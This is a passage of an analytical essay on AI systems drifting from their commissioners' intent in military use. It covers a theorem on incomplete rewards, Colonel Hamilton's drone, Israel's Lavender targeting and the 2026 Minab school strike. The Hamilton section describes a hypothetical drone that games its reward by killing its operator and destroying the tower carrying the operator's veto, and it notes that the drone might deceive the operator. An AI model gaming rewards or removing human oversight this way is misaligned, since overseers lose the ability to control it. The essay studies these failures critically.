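*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, the X-62A still did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. The sensor gap has since narrowed. In April 2026, a heat-detecting pod on the X-62A tracked a live T-38 jet and fed the data to a program that carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company made both the pod and the program, and it published no failure rate. An intercept is also simpler than a dogfight. The same month, the Air Force tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according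 to the EIN Presswire statement *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

The simulations lacked the structural limits, and the team added them before anyone flew. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem that bears on whether it would have mattered much if one limit had stayed missing. The theorem also gives a precise form to Wiener's worry about a machine that wins a war game on points.

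They assume that a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world. The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, which they express as $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with each attribute. Once the machine reaches this limit, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The reward function is continuous, covers fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each one it covers. The machine raises the reward until it can go no higher.

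If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute that the reward omits will be at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could give up more of that attribute to gain reward. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable.

The main theorem adds the condition that, for every level of utility $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. Under this condition, the machine will end up at or below any given level of utility, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every choice of rewarded attributes and every method of optimization. The condition is also necessary, because without it the result fails for at least one incomplete reward function.

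An invented example needs only two attributes. Let $x$ be how well a program shoots and $y$ how safely it flies, with zero as a satisfactory level of each. Suppose that

$$U = -2^{-x} - 2^{-y}, \qquad x + y \le 0$$

so that a severe lack of either is very bad, and once the program reaches the limit, better shooting costs safety. The designer rewards only $x$.

| Stage of training | Shooting $x$ (the reward) | Safety $y$ | Utility $U$ |
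|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3 | 3 | −8.1 |
| Best balance | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Further training | 3 | −3 | −8.1 |
| Further still | 5 | −5 | −32.0 |
| Much further | 10 | −10 | −1,024.0 |

The reward rises in every row. Training helps at first, so a designer who checked early would have good reason to continue. After the second row, each gain in shooting is outweighed by the harm that comes with it.

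The floor on safety determines how far it falls. If something outside the program, such as a structural limit or a safety filter, prevents safety from falling below −1, training ends at $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, with a utility of −2.5. The reward is still incomplete, but the commissioner is much better off than at the start.

The theorem does not apply if the reward covers everything that matters, if the machine stops well before the maximum, or if the commissioner would accept unlimited trades of one attribute for another. With $U = x + y$ in the example, moving along the limit would not lower $U$. The assumption that shooting and safety compete may be wrong over part of the range. Heron credited Falco's aim partly to smooth control, which may also put less strain on the aircraft.

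Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could leave the omitted attributes as it found them, though they concede this is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. Or people could revise the reward at regular intervals. They prove that revision can keep improving outcomes if each new reward covers what the person currently cares about most, relative to the resources it requires. The proof also assumes that the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the machine might waste resources, the only choice that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately.

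Updating a program between flights, as the X-62A's engineers did, loosely resembles the second remedy. The theorem assumes a human who can see the whole state of the world and knows how good it is, but a test engineer has only instruments and a pilot's report.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites. In his account, a human operator could forbid a strike, so the drone killed the operator to keep earning points. When the designers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken, and that this was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run as a simulation.

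The story was reported around the world, but the simulation it described never took place. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, added a notice on 2 June saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reproduces the notice. An Air Force spokesperson told The War Zone that the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton said nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

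This hypothetical illustrates how little a single penalty may achieve. The designers wanted the drone to obey the operator, but they penalized it only for killing the operator, not for destroying the tower.

The story also depends on details that are easy to miss. The simulator must include the operator and the tower as things the drone can hit, and the program must try hitting them often enough to learn that it pays. Lockheed Martin's program could never have learned this, because its simulated world contained nothing to shoot at except another aircraft. The drone must also be free to strike when no veto arrives, as a Patriot battery is in automatic mode. If it earned points only for strikes that the operator had approved, killing the operator would end its supply of points. (It might then have a reason to deceive the operator, which would need a different safeguard.)

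The story is not evidence about deployed systems, because nobody built or trained the drone. Hamilton's view that the outcome was plausible is an expert's opinion, offered without data.

Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that even a real result of this kind would not have justified abandoning such weapons, because tests are meant to find unwanted behaviour. He adds that if every reported fault brings calls to halt development, developers will learn to hide faults. Both points are reasonable, but the first assumes that the test would reveal the behaviour, and a simulator with no operator in it would have shown no fault in Hamilton's drone.

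## Lavender in Gaza, and disputed accounts of how a scoring system was used

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledges that Lavender exists, but its account of the system is incompatible with that of Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. The officers described a program that scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants, and said the army bombed people from the resulting list after very little checking. The IDF describes a database that helps analysts compare intelligence, and says that being in it does not make anyone a target.

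### What the evidence is

The first account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. All six said they had worked directly with AI that finds targets, and they spoke mostly about the first weeks of the war. The Guardian received their accounts before publication.

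The IDF denied the central claim the same day and published a longer description of its tools that June. Human Rights Watch (2024) then concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA* (the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage), a documentary featuring 24 anonymous soldiers.

These sources are less independent than they seem, since both the article and the film are Abraham's and much later commentary draws on his work. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

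### From known militants to a list

According to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, staff use Lavender when combining intelligence into profiles of possible targets. A related tool, Habsora or "the Gospel", is used in the same way for buildings. Both are decision-support systems, which recommend options while a person formally decides.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026 that draws heavily on Abraham's reporting. Woodcock and Rehak, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The army has records of some people it has confirmed as militants, and these are the positive examples. Everyone else is unlabelled, because nobody has established what they are. The program looks for patterns in the records of the confirmed militants,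 such as whom they call and where they go. It then gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for likeness to them. If $s(x_i)$ is the score of person $i$ and $t$ is the cut-off, the list is

$$L = \{\, i : s(x_i) \ge t \,\}$$

Lavender's score is calculated much like a poverty score, though here a mistake may kill someone. It is also a proxy, because it measures how much a person resembles militants, not whether they take part in fighting. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch found military publications that treated social ties, shared chat groups and repeated changes of phone or address as signs of membership. Human Rights Watch could not establish exactly what Lavender used. If Lavender used such signs, the war would have made them less reliable, because families who flee change address and borrow one another's phones.

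The list also depends on which people the designers chose as examples. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data scientists, objected that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples. Hamas governed Gaza, so many people worked for it without fighting.

In an invented example, a town of 100,000 people contains 2,000 fighters and 3,000 civil employees of the same movement, such as clerks and rescue workers, who phone many of the same people as the fighters do.

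| Training examples | Cut-off | Fighters marked | Civil employees marked | Others marked | Length of list | Not fighters | No link to the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters only | 90 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 1,100 | 9% | 5% |
| Fighters only | 70 | 1,500 | 300 | 700 | 2,500 | 40% | 28% |
| Fighters and civil employees | 90 | 900 | 1,200 | 100 | 2,200 | 59% | 5% |
| Fighters and civil employees | 70 | 1,400 | 2,200 | 900 | 4,500 | 69% | 20% |

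If the system is trained with fighters as the only examples, lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 adds 500 fighters and 900 people who are not fighters to the list. Adding civil employees to the examples doubles the list at a cut-off of 90 and makes most of the people on it civil employees. An officer who checked that list for any link to the movement would call it 95 percent accurate, but it would be mostly wrong under the IDF's published rules, which allow strikes only on members of an organized armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people taking a direct part in hostilities.

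### 37,000 people and one error in ten

According to Abraham, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. An officer quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* said this was the peak, and that the number changed all the time depending on how strictly the army defined a Hamas operative.

The officers also said that an internal check had found about one identification in ten to be wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, the mistakes would number

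$$0.10 \times 37{,}000 = 3{,}700$$

This would be the number of people marked by mistake. It can't be used to work out how many were killed, because the published accounts do not include how many people on the list the army attacked.

A man interviewed in *NAZA* gave higher figures of 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers and a 15 percent error rate, which would mean 9,000 to 10,500 wrong numbers. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* points out that these differ from Abraham's earlier figure and that the film generally omits the details needed to verify such claims. The two sets of figures could describe different dates or cut-offs, and one person may have several phone numbers, so neither set confirms or refutes the other.

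Even an honest sample check would leave a lot unknown. Suppose that officers drew 400 names at random from the list and found 40 mistakes. Allowing for chance, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would still include only people the program had marked, so it would not show how many militants the program had missed. The error rate would also be an average, and the program is probably wrong more often about people just above the cut-off than about those with the highest scores. The rate would no longer apply once somebody lowered the cut-off. And if the checkers looked at the same phone records as the program, or used the same loose definition of an operative, they would tend to repeat its mistakes.

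### Twenty seconds, and the demand for targets

According to Longreads (2024), one officer told Abraham that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. At that pace, a single officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check might catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but it would miss a man who had borrowed a militant's phone. The officers said the army had given sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence.

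Sources told the Guardian that before the war, several people would discuss each individual target and a legal adviser would sign off on it. Once the war began, one said, "We were constantly being pressured: 'bring us more targets.'" An officer who worked with Habsora similarly complained to +972 in 2023 that his superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated, according to Common Dreams' *Israel's AI-Aided Bomb Targeting Creates Massacre 'Factory' in Gaza* (2023).

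Some of the pressure allegedly came from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını* relays a +972 report that the chief of staff told the cabinet, 48 hours into the war, that the army had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000. TRT is Turkey's state broadcaster and openly hostile to Israel, and its account is second-hand at best.

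The army's wish for more targets predates the war and is better documented. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* explains that the army had created a targeting directorate to address a shortage of targets by building a bank of them in advance. A 2021 book called for a machine that would overcome the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. It was published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit.

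### The Israeli military's account

IDF (2024), a military statement last updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The military's rules require a trained analyst to assess the intelligence independently and identify the target, and an authorized intelligence officer to approve the identification. The identification must not rest solely on Lavender or Habsora. A commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The IDF says the tools reduce mistakes by giving analysts more of the relevant information.

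A military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* described five stages: intelligence, planning, legal review, a commander's authorization and real-time reassessment. He said the soldiers in *NAZA* mostly knew only the first stage. This is a fair objection to their claims about final decisions, because an analyst may never learn that a commander cancelled a strike. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some of the soldiers had taken part in final authorization, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026).

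The objection is weaker against the claims about identification, which happens in the first stage. The source said that legal advisers review the intelligence and may catch a weak case. But if they miss a mistaken identity, the commander will weigh the deaths of neighbours against a military advantage that does not exist.

Most of the IDF's statement describes its rules, while the officers describe what they say people did, so both could be accurate. But the officers' account contradicts the IDF's April 2024 claim that it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" (The Washington Times, 2024), because a score for likeness to known militants is such a prediction. The IDF has not denied that it uses technology to produce targets on a large scale (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024).

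### Later reporting

Reporters other than Abraham have since supported parts of the officers' account. According to the Jerusalem Post, the Washington Post found that senior Israeli officers disagreed about the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations got enough scrutiny. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers attack low-ranking fighters even at the risk of killing up to 20 civilians. It attributes this to an investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) cites the New York Times for a further limit of 500 civilians a day, which the army lifted after a few days.

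The IDF replied in October 2026 that *NAZA* had misunderstood its thresholds for expected civilian deaths. It says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be and were never permission to kill a fixed number of civilians. It also says they were much lower than the film's figure of 200 for a senior commander, but has not published them. The Times of Israel found that some of the film's subtitles were more definite than the spoken Hebrew, and that viewers often cannot tell how close a speaker was to the events he describes. These criticisms make the film weaker evidence than its number of witnesses would suggest, but they do not show that the testimony is false.

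A 2026 report in the newspaper Haaretz, summarized in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, weakens the case that Lavender was the main cause. A veteran said the army had brought in reservists with no intelligence background to search for "the most insignificant targets", and that they marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. If he is right, people were producing a broad and error-prone list by hand at the same time.

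Israel still uses AI to find people. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a system in Lebanon that combines data from phones, cameras, drones and social media to track members of Hezbollah. It quotes experts who warn that such systems could misidentify civilians, but gives no error rate.

### Proxy, threshold or policy

If the IDF's account is complete, Lavender is a reference tool and there is no drift to explain. If the officers are right, the gap between what the system did and what was intended could have arisen in three places, and only some of those possibilities count as drift.

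**The designers' proxy** is one possible source of drift. If commanders wanted a list of fighters, and the data scientists also trained the program on rescue workers without telling them, it would clearly have drifted by marking people the commanders did not want marked. The only public evidence for this is one officer's complaint about the training examples, and he did not establish that commanders were unaware of them.

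The cut-off can also change after the designers have finished. Rehak says that when the army had hit its initial targets and still had aircraft ready, it lowered the cut-off until the program supplied enough new targets. The number of available aircraft then determined how much evidence was enough, much as the number of rations does when officials use it to set a cut-off for food aid. This was drift if the officers who lowered the cut-off believed that the old accuracy figure still applied, because the system then departed from their intent without their noticing. If they knew that a longer list would contain a higher share of mistakes and wanted it anyway, it was a decision. Rehak has no access to the army's settings and relies on published reporting, so the claim that the army lowered the cut-off needs better support.

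The remaining possibility is that the **policy** itself was to kill large numbers of low-ranking militants quickly, and that commanders accepted a known rate of mistaken identity and the deaths of the families around them. Abraham writes that a separate program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man came home, and that the army struck people there partly because they were easier to find. One of +972's sources said in 2023 that "Everything is intentional", and Eurasia Review's *The Language Of Extermination* quotes Abraham's view that the killing was "not by accident, but by design". The IDF rejects this and says it prohibits strikes directed at civilians and tries to limit harm to them.

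If the officers describe the policy accurately, the system did what the people who commissioned it wanted, so the result is not drift, however many of the dead were civilians. A more accurate program might have marked fewer people by mistake, but under the same policy the military would still have bombed family homes. Calling the result a malfunction would shift attention from the commanders who set the policy to the engineers who carried it out.

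The army seems to have expressed two conflicting intentions. Its standing rules require independent analysis of every target, while the officers say that their superiors approved the lists wholesale and shouted for more targets. The 20-second check broke the written rules, but it went against what the commanders wanted only if those rules, and not the spoken orders, represent their intentions. The 1 p.m. order and the earlier efforts to end the shortage of targets predate the disputed strikes and suggest that the army wanted volume. They don't show that it wanted wrong names on the list. But by the officers' account the army knew the error rate and carried on, so the mistakes it had been told to expect should not be called "drift" after that point.

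The IDF could settle much of this dispute by releasing Lavender's training examples, a dated record of the cut-offs and the intelligence behind a sample of strikes. Even those files might not yield an error rate, because the army recorded everyone it killed from Lavender's list as a terrorist, according to the +972 report that TRT relays. That practice would hide mistakes. The IDF says that it tracks civilian harm and that its assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

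## The Minab school strike of 2026, and an out-of-date target record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The site had once been a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main US target database still described it as one. People mostly argue about who should have noticed that the old record was wrong, whereas the dispute over Lavender is about what the Israeli army did with a score.

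The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but had not published it by mid-October, so most of the public evidence about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. According to NDTV's summary, *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials.

### The strike and the number of dead

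Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school compound. An early legal analysis in Just Security put the number of missiles at three and the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264.

The death toll also varies by source. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the count the Minab prosecutor announced in early April. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) reports a count by the investigative outlet Drop Site News, and SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives counts from Amnesty International and Iranian state media. The senators' figures come from a July letter to the Pentagon, published by the U.S. Senate (2026).

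| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Drop Site News | at least 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| US senators | at least 175 | about 120 |
| Iranian state media | at least 182 | at least 168 |

The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 female teachers, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. More boys than girls died, although many reports call the school a girls' school. Drop Site interviewed parents, teachers and rescue workers and arrived at the same numbers, though it may have relied partly on the official list. State media's figure of 168 children may be a mislabelled total for all ages, because in March Military Times cited UN and Iranian officials as saying that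 at least 168 people of all ages had died.

### Official statements and leaked findings

The US government has said little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school, and on 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) also quotes a Pentagon official who said in July that the investigation was ongoing.

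The physical evidence suggests that the United States carried out the strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* notes that a map of American strikes presented by the US military on 4 March had a marker at Minab's location.

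By 11 March an unnamed official had told NPR that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Cooper then gave the full inquiry to an Air Force general from outside his command, who submitted it in April. Bloomberg's sources say it found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on artificial intelligence all contributed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the findings until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the final report within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days cannot begin while the Pentagon calls the inquiry unfinished.

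### How the school stayed in the database

In 2013 the school building and the naval base stood in one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. The dividing walls seem to have been complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media. It was still less than 100 yards from the IRGC installation, which may be what Cooper meant by describing it as "on" a base.

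An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. The analyst had told one other person, according to the New York Times. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating the database.

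The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes. In 2020 the congressional audit office called it "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated database called MARS, but the move is years behind schedule. Military doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, so one wrong entry can put a building on a target list and keep it off a no-strike list.

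It remains unclear how old the military's information was. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that, in NDTV's summary, did not show the school. But commercial images had already shown the pitch and the painted walls by 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the military's imagery was older than reported or less clear than the commercial images, or someone looked at the school and didn't recognize it as one. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets, including data on the IRGC base next door, was more than ten years old.

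CNN's sources said that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites largely unchecked. This order made sense for tracking locations, since a missile launcher can move within an hour, but it tacitly assumed that the use of a fixed site would not change. Updating everything would have taken far longer than the military had. When it began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea in 2017, the critical part alone took more than a year.

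### What Maven does

The record then went into the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Maven shows satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display. It can recognize objects in images, rank targets and recommend weapons for them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations of the system. In these, the user picks a target the software has detected, compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same system.

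The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. People familiar with the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Minab site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in its military label remained high throughout.

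The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data that went into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. If that describes the contract correctly, Maven could have fully met its specification, which would have been to organize and rank the records it received on the assumption that they were true.

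Critics of Maven often cite its errors in recognizing objects in images. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad weather, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures are two years old and probably have little to do with Minab. The IRGC label came from a database, and nobody has reported that Maven's image recognition classified the school.

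### The reported role of Claude

Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the model. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats press reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

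"Suggested" may overstate what Claude did. Kaine (2026), a senator's letter to Hegseth, refers to "preselected lists of targets", and a program that ranks an existing list has not chosen what is on it. The published accounts do not establish whether Claude processed the Minab record, how it ranked the site if it did, whether anyone relied on text it wrote, or what information it could access. A language model given only the words "IRGC naval facility" and a set of coordinates could not find out about a school, while one that could search the web might have found the school's own site. The reporting also does not show that any AI system decided by itself to attack.

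### Why several reviews could miss the same error

Several groups reviewed the Minab target, and none stopped the strike. Adding reviewers normally reduces mistakes, but only if the reviewers can detect them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year one fixed military site in 500 turns to civilian use and nobody updates its record. After ten years the share of wrong records is

$$1 - 0.998^{10} \approx 2\%$$

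or about 20 in a list of 1,000. Let $W$ be the number of wrong records, and let $v$ be the share of them that the material in front of the reviewers could reveal. If each of $k$ reviewers independently spots such an error with probability $p$, the number that gets through is

$$W\big[(1-v) + v(1-p)^k\big]$$

With $W = 20$ and $p = 0.5$, this gives:

| Errors the material could reveal | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers |
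|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Half | 15 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If every reviewer relies on the same out-of-date record, adding a fifth reviewer does nothing to catch its errors. One person with a recent photograph would help more than four extra lawyers reading the same record. Leaks from officials suggest that Minab was close to this case, although the imagery specialists may have had a chance to notice a problem.

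The mistaken belief about Maven would have made this worse. Suppose that the software warns about a share $f$ of outdated records and never gives a false warning. If $q$ is the share of all records that are outdated, then for a record without a warning

$$P(\text{outdated} \mid \text{no warning}) = \frac{q(1-f)}{q(1-f) + 1 - q}$$

If $q$ is 2 percent, an officer who thinks Maven flags nine in ten outdated records will estimate the risk that an unflagged target's record is outdated at about 0.2 percent. If Maven flags none of them, the risk is 2 percent, ten times what he believes.

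This would be a form of automation bias, like the Patriot crews' trust in the computer's label, except that people would have been trusting the absence of an alarm. The leaks don't show how common the belief was or whether it changed anyone's decision on Minab. Officers with only minutes for each target might have skipped the check even if they had known exactly what Maven could do.

### Who or what was to blame

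Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans were to blame because they had let the data they maintained for Maven go out of date (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab to two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed ten civilians in 2021. The other killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, before Project Maven began, which shows that the military could make this kind of error without Maven.

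It is harder to say whether the error could have happened at this speed without software. Preparing more than 1,000 targets in a few days would have needed many more people, and some of them might have looked at a current map. Over-reliance on AI is therefore a plausible contributing cause, but the out-of-date record is the more basic one, because with a correct entry the school would presumably not have been on the target list, however much anyone trusted Maven.

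Staff cuts removed one of the better chances to catch the mistake. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. These specialists map where civilians live and work, so they would have brought in information that the target record lacked. None of them reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require them to. Even the old team would have had little time for each target. If ten people had split 1,000 targets over three twelve-hour days, they would have had about 22 minutes per target, enough to search for a school online, while one person would have had about two minutes.

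The collapse of negotiations shortly before the war left less time for the work, but the haste was partly a choice, because the targets were pre-planned. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under the Biden administration, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit such targets is different from reacting to an attack, "especially when the operations are launched by choice". The military presumably wanted surprise, and might have lost it by spending a week checking fixed sites. Surprise could justify hitting a missile battery on old intelligence, but it is a weak reason for hitting every building on the list on the same day.

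The most damaging claim against commanders comes from three CNN sources, who said that the Pentagon's targeting systems contained warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. "It was obviously old info," one said. This is compatible with the report that the 2019 remark never reached commanders, because an alert about a record's age would have given them a reason to look at the site without showing what had changed there.

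Under US doctrine a commander may order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind each target, including any new imagery and any disagreement among analysts. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether it used this process. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field for two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

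According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission said that the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

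Nobody has produced evidence that the United States wanted to hit a school, so "drift" is a fair name for what happened to the record between 2016 and the start of the war. The word does not fit the approval if CNN's sources are right that commanders knew by then that some of their information was old and accepted the risk. They probably did not know that the risk included this school.

### Who was responsible for the data

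The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs both databases, Palantir supplies the software that reads from them, and Centcom picks the targets. Each could assume that another was checking for outdated records. The DIA did not directly answer Bloomberg's questions about the mislabelled school, but said its analysts draw on all intelligence sources to maintain their data. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government remains primarily responsible for what goes into Maven. They added that it is not uncommon for users of such tools to come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

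Palantir's defence is partly reasonable, since a company that doesn't own the intelligence can't be expected to know what stands on a plot of land in Minab. But it could have made sure that users knew what the software did not check. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with them said they had already found some anomalies, so a check of this kind was feasible. It could have saved the school only if it was able to read the analyst's remark or a public map, and the published descriptions don't cover that.

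The military's follow-up has a similar gap. Within a week of the strike, it completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. These stages are verification, and a strike on the wrong building can pass them if the building was on the target list. In the next stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the available intelligence. CNN's sources, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, said nobody had ordered that stage by early July. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the independent inquiry. Others said Centcom had "locked down" the inquiry's interviews, so commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

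### Changes at Central Command

Centcom has announced little that deals directly with out-of-date records. To help with the Iran campaign, it refilled a few of the civilian-harm posts it had lost. Cooper told Congress that the command was working to improve how it prevents civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject at its Tampa headquarters with technical experts and some foreign allies. Its spokesman described the symposium as part of a practice of "periodically convening experts". Senators had asked in July for a plan with specific corrective actions, but none was public by mid-October.

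The Pentagon also revised its doctrine in April. The new version says commands should issue guidance on reducing civilian injuries and consider criteria for positively identifying a target, but it leaves target vetting optional. In June the Pentagon introduced an AI project along the lines of an automated check against public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag a mismatch for a person to examine. It is also expanding its use of Maven, which every regional command had by March. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports on a memo from that month that set out plans to give the system stable long-term funding.

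## Experiments on whether similar engineers make the same mistakes

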